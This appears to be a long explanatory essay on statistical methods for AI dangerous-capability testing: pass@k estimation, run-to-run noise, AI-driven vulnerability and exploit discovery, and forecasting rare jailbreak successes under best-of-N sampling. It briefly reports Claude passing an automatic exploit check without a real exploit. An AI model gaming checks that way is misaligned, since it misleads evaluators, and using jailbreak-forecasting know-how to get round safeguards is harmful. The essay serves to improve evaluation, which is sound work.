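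OpenAI publishes only the pass@1 for one of its autonomy tests, which consists of 20 research and engineering problems that each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest pass@1, at 8.33%. That score could mean that it solved two of the problems most of the time, which would give a pass@12 of about 10%, or that it solved each of the 20 problems one time in twelve, which would give a pass@12 of 65%. An automated researcher that solved 65% of such problems within twelve attempts would be much more useful than one that could solve only the same two.

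In a test by the security company Irregular, included in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card, the model had an average success rate of 11% on eleven long attack scenarios but solved five of them at least once. GPT-5.2 had solved only one. GPT-5.4's success rate on the five it solved must have averaged about 24%, so it had a fair chance on nearly half the scenarios, which is not clear from the 11% average alone.

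Pass@1 also barely separates two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. In one configuration, Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 35.4% and DeepSWE-preview had 34.4%, but Devstral-2's pass@5 was about 60%, seven points above DeepSWE-preview's.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited record

The estimator already applied to the Mythos results, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) for c successes in n attempts, is correct on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, any group of k attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of groups that contain only failures is also (1 − p)^k. Substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k can give an estimate that is far off. With 16 attempts and p = 5%, the true pass@12 is 46%, but this simpler calculation gives 36% on average.

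With 16 attempts and k = 12, a task scores 0 if no attempt succeeds, 75% if one does, and 95% if two do. OpenAI's description of its calculation is ambiguous, since it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). If this means the most favourable 12 of the 16, one success earns full credit and the published figure is a pass@16. For tasks with p = 5%, that would raise the expected score from 46% to 56%.

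The estimator is noisiest when n equals k. There is then only one possible group, so each task contributes either 0 or 1, and a single attempt can decide which. With p = 5% and twelve attempts, each task has a 46% chance of contributing 1. The standard deviation for one task is √(0.46 × 0.54), or about 0.5, so the standard error for the average of 20 such tasks is about 11 percentage points. A score of 30% or 60% would be unremarkable, and the scores of two equally capable models could easily differ by 15 points.

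Extra attempts reduce this noise. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for one task:

variance = Σ h(c)² × P(c) − (1 − (1 − p)^k)².

Here h(c) is the estimate after c successes, P(c) is the binomial probability of c successes in n attempts, and the sum runs over every c from 0 to n. For the 20 tasks in the example, the standard error falls from 11.1 points with 12 attempts per task to 9.3 with 16 and 3.4 with 100. OpenAI's four additional attempts are therefore useful, but most of the noise remains.

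### More attempts cannot make up for missing tasks

All of these errors concern a fixed set of tasks, but a safety report usually needs to support a conclusion about a wider population of tasks. Suppose that a test has M tasks drawn at random from that population, with N attempts at each. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance of the average = T/M + W/(N × M).

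T is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of one attempt at a task with success rate p. Adding tasks shrinks both the term containing T and the term containing W, while making more attempts per task shrinks only the term containing W.

If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the variance between tasks (T) is 1/12 and the average variance within a task (W) is 1/6. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is 11.2 percentage points. Making 20 attempts at each task, or 400 in total, reduces it to 6.8 points, and further attempts at the same tasks can't reduce it below 6.5. If the testers spread the 400 attempts over 400 different tasks instead, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

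Rare capabilities make the shortage of tasks more serious. If a model can solve 5% of all possible tasks of some kind, a random set of 20 will contain none that it can solve 36% of the time (0.95^20). The model would then fail every attempt, however many the testers ran. They would need 59 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one that it can solve. If the model also succeeds on only 10% of its attempts at solvable tasks, the testers have a 59% chance of seeing at least one success when they run 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Running one attempt at each of 400 tasks raises that chance to 87% with the same total number of attempts.

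Testers seldom have 400 tasks. Someone has to build each one, make it run reliably and write a grader for it, and OpenAI could run only 34 of the 40 existing CVE-Bench challenges because of infrastructure problems. Long tasks are even scarcer. METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, has only five tasks in its suite of 228 that would take a person 16 hours or more. If a system could do one in five tasks of that length, there would be a one-in-three chance that a random set of five included none it could do. A system that failed all five after unlimited attempts might still be able to do up to 45% of such tasks. The other 223 tasks can show how performance falls as tasks get longer, but using them to draw conclusions about the longest tasks requires extrapolation.

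The balance changes when two models attempt the same tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores and much of the variation between tasks cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the variance of a difference between models A and B as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is large if both models tend to succeed on the same questions. In a set of 500 mathematics questions with 1,000 answers per question, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much standard error to comparisons as the randomness of the answers did. Repeated attempts then help a great deal. Wang's example is a 164-question programming test on which two models each score about 50%. Treated as separate samples with one answer per question, the scores would have to differ by about 12 points to be significant. Comparing the models question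 by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between two and four points.

Repeated attempts are therefore a good way to find out whether a new model is better than the last one on the same tasks. They help less in testing whether a model meets an absolute threshold, such as solving half of all hour-long programming problems. The sampled tasks may happen to be unusually easy or hard, and there is no other model's score on the same tasks to offset that error.

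### How much scores vary from run to run

The best measurements of this variation come from ordinary programming tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two temperature settings and two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools). The standard deviation of a single run's overall score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points across configurations, with a median of 1.5. For example, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs with one scaffold, with scores ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran it once before a small change and once after could have reported a gain of five percentage points even if the change had no effect.

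Lowering the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. For one combination of model and scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

Dangerous-capability tests have far fewer than 500 tasks, so their scores should vary more. If tasks behaved as they did in this study, the standard deviation of a single run would be about five points with 45 tasks and nearly nine with 15. Averaging ten runs would cut these figures to about a third. Small differences between system cards therefore call for caution. On CVE-Bench, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 86% and GPT-5.4 mini scored 83%, a difference of three successes in 102 attempts.

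Changes to the set-up affected scores much more than luck did. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero. If the aim was to measure Devstral-2's best performance, more attempts with the weaker scaffold would have given a more precise estimate that was still too low.

### Pass@1 or pass@k

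Testers can estimate pass@1 without bias from one attempt per task, whereas the standard estimator of pass@k needs at least k attempts per task. Pass@1 is also easier to compare across companies, because a pass@12 from one company and an "any success in 16" from another are different quantities. Milletarì and Kundu add that users want an agent to succeed without repeated requests, and that retrying a long task can take a lot of time and computing power. An attacker who gets only one chance before defenders respond also needs to succeed on the first attempt. Expected cost per success, which Irregular also measures, directly accounts for the expense of failed attempts.

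Pass@1 also ranks models more consistently than pass@k. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 80 attempts at each problem in four mathematics contests and checked how many attempts it took for the ranking to settle. In one contest, pass@k needed about 70 attempts on average, compared with 44 for a method that ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy. In another, pass@k needed 49 and the other method 27. In the remaining two, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle. They propose replacing pass@k with an estimate of the success rate and an interval around it, and declaring no winner when the intervals overlap.

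That comparison favours average accuracy to some extent, because Hariri and colleagues took the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts as the correct one. Someone who wants to know which model is more dangerous after a dozen retries needs a different ranking. The noise of pass@k also matters less when successes are rare. In the earlier example, with 20 tasks at p = 5% and twelve attempts each, estimating p from pass@12 gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 from pass@1. The difference is small because few tasks have more than one success, so little information is lost by recording only whether a task had any. At p = 50%, however, nearly every task has at least one success in twelve attempts, so pass@12 is almost useless for estimating p.

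The main argument for pass@k is that it shows how many tasks a model can solve at least occasionally. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on 507 business tasks. Training improved pass@1 in all five business areas, by 4 to 14 points. At k = 5 the two versions no longer differed significantly, and at k = 20 their scores were almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. If these had been hazardous tasks, the rise in pass@1 would have suggested a new danger, but pass@20 would have shown that most of that danger already existed in the original model for anyone willing to retry.

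Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and the probability that all k attempts succeed. For DeepSWE-preview, that probability was 15.5% at k = 5, less than half the model's pass@1.

An even simpler improvement would be to publish the number of attempts and successes for every task. Readers could then calculate pass@1, apply any solved-task rule and estimate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts. Estimates for larger k require assumptions about how success rates are distributed across tasks. For OpenAI's cyber range, a success count from 0 to 16 would replace each pass or fail, which would distinguish a scenario that GPT-5.4 solved once from one that it solved every time.

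## One success in a hundred runs: AI search for software flaws

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan tested how often AI models could find a security flaw he had already found by hand. The flaw was in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code, told it which class of flaw to look for, and repeated the request 100 times. o3 had no tools and couldn't run the code, so each attempt was one prompt and one written answer.

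o3 found the flaw in 8 of the 100 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, to see whether it could work from whole files, and made another 100 attempts. Only one of them found the known flaw. In the output of the others, he came across a report of a similar flaw that he had not known about, and which the kernel's developers have since fixed. (Willison, in a blog entry also titled *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gives the count of one in 100 for the new flaw, but in Heelan's own post it belongs to the known one.)

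| Model and amount of code | Found the known flaw | Exact 95% interval for p | Chance that ten attempts all fail, across that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 | 3.5% to 15.2% | 19% to 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 41% to 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 69% to 100% |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 57% to 99.7% |

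In a test of ten attempts, a model that succeeds 8% of the time has a 43% chance of failing every attempt, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 90% chance. If Heelan had given o3 and 3.7 Sonnet ten attempts each on the shorter code, the chance that neither succeeded would have been 32%. In that case, he could have reported in good faith that neither model could find the flaw.

With a hundred attempts per model, o3 succeeded significantly more often than 3.5 Sonnet (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.007), but the difference between the two Claude models was not significant. 3.7 Sonnet succeeded three times and 3.5 Sonnet never did. If the two were equally good, three successes in their 200 attempts would all come from the same model 25% of the time. 3.7 Sonnet would have needed six successes for the difference to be significant.

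Scoring zero in 100 attempts doesn't establish that 3.5 Sonnet is worse than 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded three times. A model with a true success rate of 3% would score zero only about 5% of the time, but the 3% is an estimate from just three successes. If both models really succeeded in 1.5% of attempts, 3.5 Sonnet would score zero in 22% of such tests. Telling a true rate of 3% from a true rate of 1% with 80% power takes more than 800 attempts per model. Heelan's estimate that o3 was two to three times better than 3.7 Sonnet is also uncertain because it rests on few successes (p = 0.21). The drop from eight successes to one with the longer code has better support (p = 0.03).

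Low success rates also make it hard to improve elicitation. Heelan's prompt asked o3 to report nothing rather than risk a false report, but he hadn't run enough evaluations to know whether the prompt helped. Even if a new prompt doubled the success rate from 8% to 16%, he would have needed more than 250 attempts with each prompt to detect the improvement with 80% power.

### Recognising the true report

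On the shorter code, o3 found no flaw in 66 attempts, correctly reported the flaw in eight, and produced 28 false reports. These add up to 102 rather than 100, perhaps because some attempts produced more than one report. Of its 36 reports, 8 (22%) were correct. On the longer code, Heelan put the ratio of true to false reports at about 1 to 50. If each report takes an hour to check, finding a correct one would take an average of four and a half hours on the shorter code and about 50 on the longer code.

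Heelan knew that his test code contained a flaw. In unfamiliar code, which may not contain one, a larger share of o3's reports would be false. Suppose that only one in ten pieces of code contains a flaw, and that o3 makes false reports at the same rate in all code. A hundred attempts, each on a different piece, would then yield on average 28 false reports and 0.8 correct ones. Repeating the attempts on each piece and keeping only the findings that recur would leave fewer reports to check, but it would also discard a flaw that o3 finds only once in a hundred attempts.

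Heelan realised from the new report that his proposed fix for the original flaw was incomplete. When he went back through o3's earlier output, he found this problem already described in some attempts. He doubted he would have read every report carefully enough to notice, because so many were false.

Software maintainers face the same problem when strangers send them AI-written reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that asking a model to find a "problem" in some code takes little effort, while dealing with a plausible but wrong report is slow. A model with a 1% success rate can therefore be nearly useless to someone who has to read everything it writes, but valuable to someone who can check its output automatically.

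In reply to a reader, Heelan argued that it doesn't matter if 99% of a model's output is nonsense, as long as something can filter it out. He compared the method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software a huge number of generated inputs and checks for crashes.

### Crashes and captured files

Requiring a crash is a good way to filter out false reports. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run the software under examination with an input that triggers the suspected flaw. A separate tool then detects whether the program has misused its memory. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 described real bugs. The formula used for an unbroken series of failed attempts gives an upper confidence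 bound of 2.6% on the rate of false reports.

But a crash doesn't prove that an attacker could use the bug. Anthropic counts 22 security vulnerabilities from this work, compared with 112 reports. It acknowledges that some of the crashes had no bearing on security, and people still had to work out which ones did. Three Anthropic researchers checked the first vulnerability before filing it, and by then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without checking each case first.

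This backlog has since grown. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate findings as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%, and confirmed 6,009. The 94% confirmation rate is far better than Heelan's ratio, but it may not hold for the other 31,590. Carlini and colleagues explain that Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample.

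Anthropic has a stricter automatic check for exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something it should not allow. To pass, the model has to read a secret file and copy its contents elsewhere, which the software is supposed to prevent. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that they had to tighten even this check several times, because Claude found ways to pass without a real exploit.

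Such loopholes distort results most when true successes are rare. In about 350 attempts with two real successes, a check that wrongly accepted 1% of failures would add three or four false successes, outnumbering the real ones. Ben Asher and colleagues also confirmed one of the successful exploits by analyzing it by hand. Automatic filtering makes this practical because only a few attempts need human review.

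A model can also capture a file without exploiting the intended flaw. In ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software, a model must exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Opus 4.6 retrieved the string 36 times but used the intended flaw in only 15 of those cases. An AI judge decided whether the model had used the intended flaw. When Anthropic later used the benchmark, the judge was the same model as the one under test, so the two could share blind spots.

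### From two successes to 181

The two real successes came from Opus 4.6, in a test that began after the Firefox search. Anthropic asked the model to write exploits for the flaws the model had found. The company ran the test several hundred times from different starting points and spent about $4,000, or roughly $11 per attempt. Ben Asher and colleagues report around 350 attempts and say they varied the hints to give the model the best chance. The test environment lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what a compromised page can reach, so neither exploit would have worked against an ordinary copy of Firefox.

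Two successes in 350 attempts is a rate of 0.6%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.07% to about 2%. This is an average over different starting points and hints, and the rate for any one of them could be much higher or lower. At a rate of 0.6%, a test with 30 attempts, the number Anthropic uses in many of its other tests, would produce no successes 84% of the time, and a test with 100 attempts would produce none 56% of the time.

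Ben Asher and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other Claude models, and none succeeded. They call Opus 4.6 the first model they have seen write a browser exploit with minimal help. Opus 4.6 may well be better than the others, but the counts alone are weak evidence of that. If all six models had been equally good and each had made 350 attempts, both successes would have come from the same model about one time in six.

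A month later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card describes a fixed test that the company had developed from the experiment. The test includes five attempts from each of 50 crash categories, for a total of 250. A full exploit scores 1 and partial control of the program scores 0.5. Carlini and colleagues report 181 full exploits and 29 cases of partial control for Mythos Preview. *Firefox 147*, hugobowne's summary of the system card's charts, lists a full success rate of 0.8% for Opus 4.6, which is two of 250.

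| Model, in order of release | Full exploits in 250 attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 72.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% |

The 250 attempts covered 50 categories, but Anthropic found that almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from. In a second version of the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview's full success rate fell to 4.4%, according to hugobowne, although it still gained at least partial control in 85% of attempts. Most of the jump from 2 to 181 therefore came from learning to exploit those two flaws reliably. Mythos Preview could use four flaws in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

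Removing the two flaws helped one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made at least partial progress in 4.4% of attempts on the full test and 12% without them. After reading a few of the records, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as promising and spent its effort on them without success. A low success rate can thus reflect a poor choice of where to start, which a person guiding the model could correct.

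### What the near-zero rate predicted

Anthropic read the two successes as a warning. In March it wrote that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long, and in April Mythos Preview proved this right. But the April article describes about a month of testing, so some people at Anthropic may already have seen the new model at work when the company published this prediction.

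No one could have predicted the size of the jump from the success rate alone. Suppose an exploit takes ten equally hard steps and the model must get each one right. With a 60% success rate per step, it would complete 0.6% of attempts (0.6^10), and with 97% it would complete 74%. Real exploits are less regular, but the example shows how steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden improvement in the overall success rate.

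In the same example, two successes and no successes lead to almost the same forecast. If all 350 attempts had failed, the upper confidence bound on the overall success rate would have been 0.85%, which still allows a per-step success rate of up to 62%. The two successes prove that the model can do the task, but failing every attempt would have been little reason to expect the next model to fail.

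Partial scores gave more warning than full successes. By hugobowne's figures, Opus 4.6 made at least partial progress in 15% of attempts on the formal test, nearly twenty times its rate of full success. But partial control doesn't always lead to full exploits soon afterwards. On the harder version, Mythos Preview gained partial control in 85% of attempts and produced a full exploit in 4.4%.

Later results on the same test are harder to interpret. Opus 5 came out after Mythos 5 and did worse, so even a clear trend in the strongest models doesn't determine how often the next release will succeed. The flaws are also public now, and in March Anthropic published a detailed account of how Claude had exploited one of them, which may be in the training data of later models. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when working on known Linux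 flaws, which is why they prefer to test models on unreported flaws.

Evidence from outside the company is consistent with a real change in the ability to find flaws. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Carlini as having found several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, where Heelan had also worked, after never having found one before. More people were also searching with better tools, so neither fact gives a success rate per attempt.

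On some tests, success has remained rare. Anthropic also tests whether its models can find and exploit flaws in fully patched open-source programs without hints. In about 7,000 attempts, each from a different starting point, Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity levels once. Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control of the program, ten times, or in 0.14% of attempts. A later version of the test used about 830 starting points, all chosen because they had known crashes, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 reached the top level 17 times, or about 2%. Someone who looked only at the Firefox test would have expected a much faster rise, and that test received more attention partly because its result was so striking.

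A fairer check would follow every task in a large set, including those on which the older model never succeeded. The ExploitGym totals from Cheng and colleagues allow a rough version of this check. Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw on 15 of the 898 tasks, and Mythos Preview did so on 157. Even if Mythos Preview repeated all 15 earlier successes, at least 142 of its successes were on tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed, where there had been no early success to serve as a warning.

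## Predicting thousands of attempts from a few: experiments on repeated sampling

Heelan's 100 attempts per model were enough to reveal a success rate of 8%, but he would almost certainly have missed a rate of one in 10,000. An attacker with enough money can make thousands of attempts, and the users of a popular model can make millions between them. Testers who can't afford that many attempts can try to predict their results from a smaller number.

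Two experiments in 2024 suggested that this might work. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, in *Large Language Monkeys*, had models make 10,000 independent attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. Hughes, Price and colleagues, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 attempts per request to get models to ignore their safeguards. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that the average success rate followed the same kind of curve in both:

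−ln(pass@k) ≈ A × k^(−a).

This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in k divides the left-hand side by the same factor. The exponent, a, determines how fast the left-hand side falls. Once pass@k is close to 100%, −ln(pass@k) nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved.

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this curve to results from Pythia, a family of small language models, on 128 competition problems for school students. The largest model had an exponent of 0.37, and its fitted curve gives a success rate of 1.6% with one attempt per problem, 47% with 100 and 87% with 10,000. The smallest model had an exponent of 0.19, and its curve gives 0.03%, 4% and 26%. Ten attempts at each of the 128 problems would most likely have produced no success from the smallest model, although it could solve about a quarter of them within 10,000 attempts each.

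### Why the average improves so slowly

A power law is surprising here because no single task follows one. The chance that all k attempts at one task fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential decline on individual mathematics problems and safeguard requests.

The slow decline in the average comes from differences between tasks. Easy tasks succeed within a few attempts, and after that the unsolved share depends on tasks with very low success rates. If f(p) is the density of success rates across tasks, the average failure probability is

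∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is about 1/k or smaller. Only the shape of f near zero therefore matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(a−1) there. Substituting u = kp gives

∫ C p^(a−1) e^(−kp) dp = C k^(−a) ∫ u^(a−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(a) k^(−a).

The gamma function Γ(a) does not depend on k, so the average failure probability falls as k^(−a). Intuitively, the tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the share of such tasks is proportional to k^(−a). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form if the average follows a power law.

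One model in the safeguard experiment, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Its safeguards failed on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of requests with success rates near zero to slow the rise in the average success rate as attempts increased.

The fitted exponents were all below 0.5, which implies many very hard tasks. With an exponent of 0.37, lowering the threshold for the success rate p tenfold reduces the share of tasks below it by a factor of only 2.3. Of every 100 tasks with a success rate under 1%, about 43 would be under 0.1% and about 18 under 0.01%.

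The effect is easy to calculate if success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters a and b has mean a/(a + b), and its density near zero is proportional to p^(a−1). For Beta(1, 99), the mean success rate is 1% and the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 99/(99 + k). The table compares Beta(1, 99) with a set of tasks that all have p = 1%, and with a beta distribution that has the same mean but the exponent of the largest Pythia model.

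| Attempts per task | Every task has p = 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.37, 36.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 91% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 88% |

After ten attempts per task, the three averages are almost the same. After a thousand, practically all tasks in one set are solved, while three in ten in another are still unsolved. Assuming equal success rates would therefore overestimate how many tasks a thousand attempts would solve. That errs on the side of caution for the average, but if the one task that matters has an above-average p, the same assumption would underestimate the chance of success on it.

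Dangerous-capability tests may not have the same spread of difficulty as these benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately mix easy and hard problems, and partly because researchers are more likely to pursue and publish striking patterns.

### Estimating the spread of success rates

The simplest way to forecast pass@k is to plot it for small k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give four reasons why this can mislead. The points on the plot are not independent, because the estimates for every k come from the same attempts. They also differ greatly in precision. With 100 attempts at one task with p = 1%, the standard deviation of the estimate is one percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points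 for pass@100, but an ordinary line fit gives both the same weight. The true curve may not be a power law. Even when it is, the law may hold only for values of k larger than any the testers have tried.

The last problem can make a forecast badly wrong even with perfect data. For Beta(1, 99), the exact values of pass@k are 1% at one attempt and 9.2% at ten. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes predicts 84% for 100 attempts, where the true value is 50%, and 772% for 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues saw forecasts above 100% in practice and capped them there. The version of the law in the 2024 experiments uses −ln(pass@k) and can't exceed 100%, but a line fitted to the same two values predicts only 53% for 1,000 attempts, where the true value is 91%. Kazdan and colleagues describe only the first version as their baseline, so their results don't establish how well the second would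 have done.

Their own method estimates the distribution of p directly. It assumes that each task's success rate comes from a beta distribution and that attempts at the task then succeed or fail independently at that rate. The probability of c successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen task is then

C(n, c) × B(c + a, n − c + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. This is the beta-binomial distribution. A computer searches for the a and b that make the observed counts for all tasks together most probable, and the forecast follows from them:

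pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

Unlike the standard estimator, this works even when k exceeds the number of attempts per task. The beta-binomial fit also never sets p to zero for a task on which all ten attempts failed, and it gives more weight to 1,000 failures than to ten.

Because tasks can have different numbers of attempts, testers are free to concentrate on the hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues' algorithm chooses a task for each new attempt as follows:

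1. Find the tasks with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among those, choose the one with the fewest attempts, picking at random if several are tied.
3. Make one attempt, record the result and repeat until the budget runs out.

Once a problem is solved, it gets no further attempts until every other problem has also been solved once. If 20 of 128 problems are never solved, each will receive several hundred of the 10,000 budgeted attempts, whereas an equal split would give every problem 78.

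The mathematical argument for this rule is only approximate. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the best number of attempts at a task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), assuming the tester already knows p. When k is 1,000, this number is highest for tasks that succeed one time in 2,000, which should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as tasks that succeed one time in 100. It falls again as p approaches zero, so practically impossible tasks should get few attempts. But the algorithm can't distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones and makes many attempts at both.

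### How accurate the forecasts were

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering programming, mathematics and safeguard requests. They gave each forecasting method a small part of the record, had it predict pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000, and compared the prediction with the result from all 10,000 attempts. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate overall. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. Because this measure squares each error, a tenfold reduction means the typical error was about a third as large.

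It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the choice of tasks to attempt, because the new method combined a better fit with the adaptive algorithm, while the competing methods divided their attempts equally. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily separate the two effects on real data, so they used simulations. In one, they spread the success rates of 64 tasks evenly between 0 and 100% and allowed 256 attempts in total. The typical error at k = 1,000 was 0.4 percentage points with equal allocation and 0.2 with adaptive allocation. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the tasks' observed success rates into bins before fitting a distribution, had errors of 17 points with equal allocation and 5 with adaptive allocation.

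This simulation was a very easy test for the new method, so the results on real data are better evidence of its accuracy. An even spread is a beta distribution, so the method's assumption about the distribution's shape was exactly right. The correct answer was also close to 99.9%, so any method that predicted nearly complete success would have scored well.

Separate work also supports the beta-binomial approach. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it with 100 attempts per request to predict the results of 1,000 attempts at getting past safeguards. Their abstract gives a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline, although their introduction gives the first figure as 1.25.

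### Forecasting from the highest success rates

The methods described so far predict what share of tasks will eventually be solved, which depends on the hardest ones. A developer may instead want to know whether any of 100,000 differently worded requests will get a model to do something dangerous. The answer depends on the requests most likely to succeed.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this question and tested it on requests for dangerous information that models normally refuse to give. In most of their experiments, instead of counting successes, they calculated the probability that a model would write one exact answer by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the answer's successive tokens. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure a probability of one in a billion, but it understates the chance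 of a useful answer because it ignores every other wording of the same information.

From these probabilities, the forecast proceeds in four steps:

1. Convert each request's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest score among n requests, and convert that score back into a probability.

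The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line means that −ln of the highest probability falls as a power law in the number of requests. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Extending the line gives about one in 460 among 10,000 requests and one in 60 among 100,000.

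Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probabilities in sets of up to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With an error that large, a request forecast to work one time in a million could easily work one time in 300.

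For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests. That method underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the forecast from the top ten. The fit depends mostly on typical requests, which contain little information about the rare ones that succeed. Underestimates are the worse error in safety work because they make a model look safer than it is.

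A large number of requests can be dangerous together even if each one is unlikely to succeed. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-50,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined probability. Their forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell-curve method.

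The method would be hard to apply to a cyber range, because a network attack can succeed through countless sequences of commands and there is no single answer whose probability a tester could calculate. The tester would have to estimate each p by counting successes, as Jones and colleagues did in a smaller experiment with 10,000 requests. They usually sampled 100 answers per request, but increased this to 500 when fewer than ten requests had produced any success. Fitting a line requires about ten requests that sometimes succeed.

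### When every attempt at a task fails

Zero-success tasks are also a problem for the beta-binomial forecast, because they have the most influence on pass@k at large k but their records contain the least information about p. After 100 failures, a success rate of zero and a rate of one in 1,000 are both plausible, yet in 10,000 further attempts success would be impossible at the first rate and almost certain at the second.

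The method fills this gap with evidence from other tasks. If many tasks succeed once or twice in 100 attempts, the fitted curve implies that many others have success rates just below what the test can detect. This inference is reasonable if difficulty varies smoothly, but a task can also be impossible for a model that lacks an essential skill.

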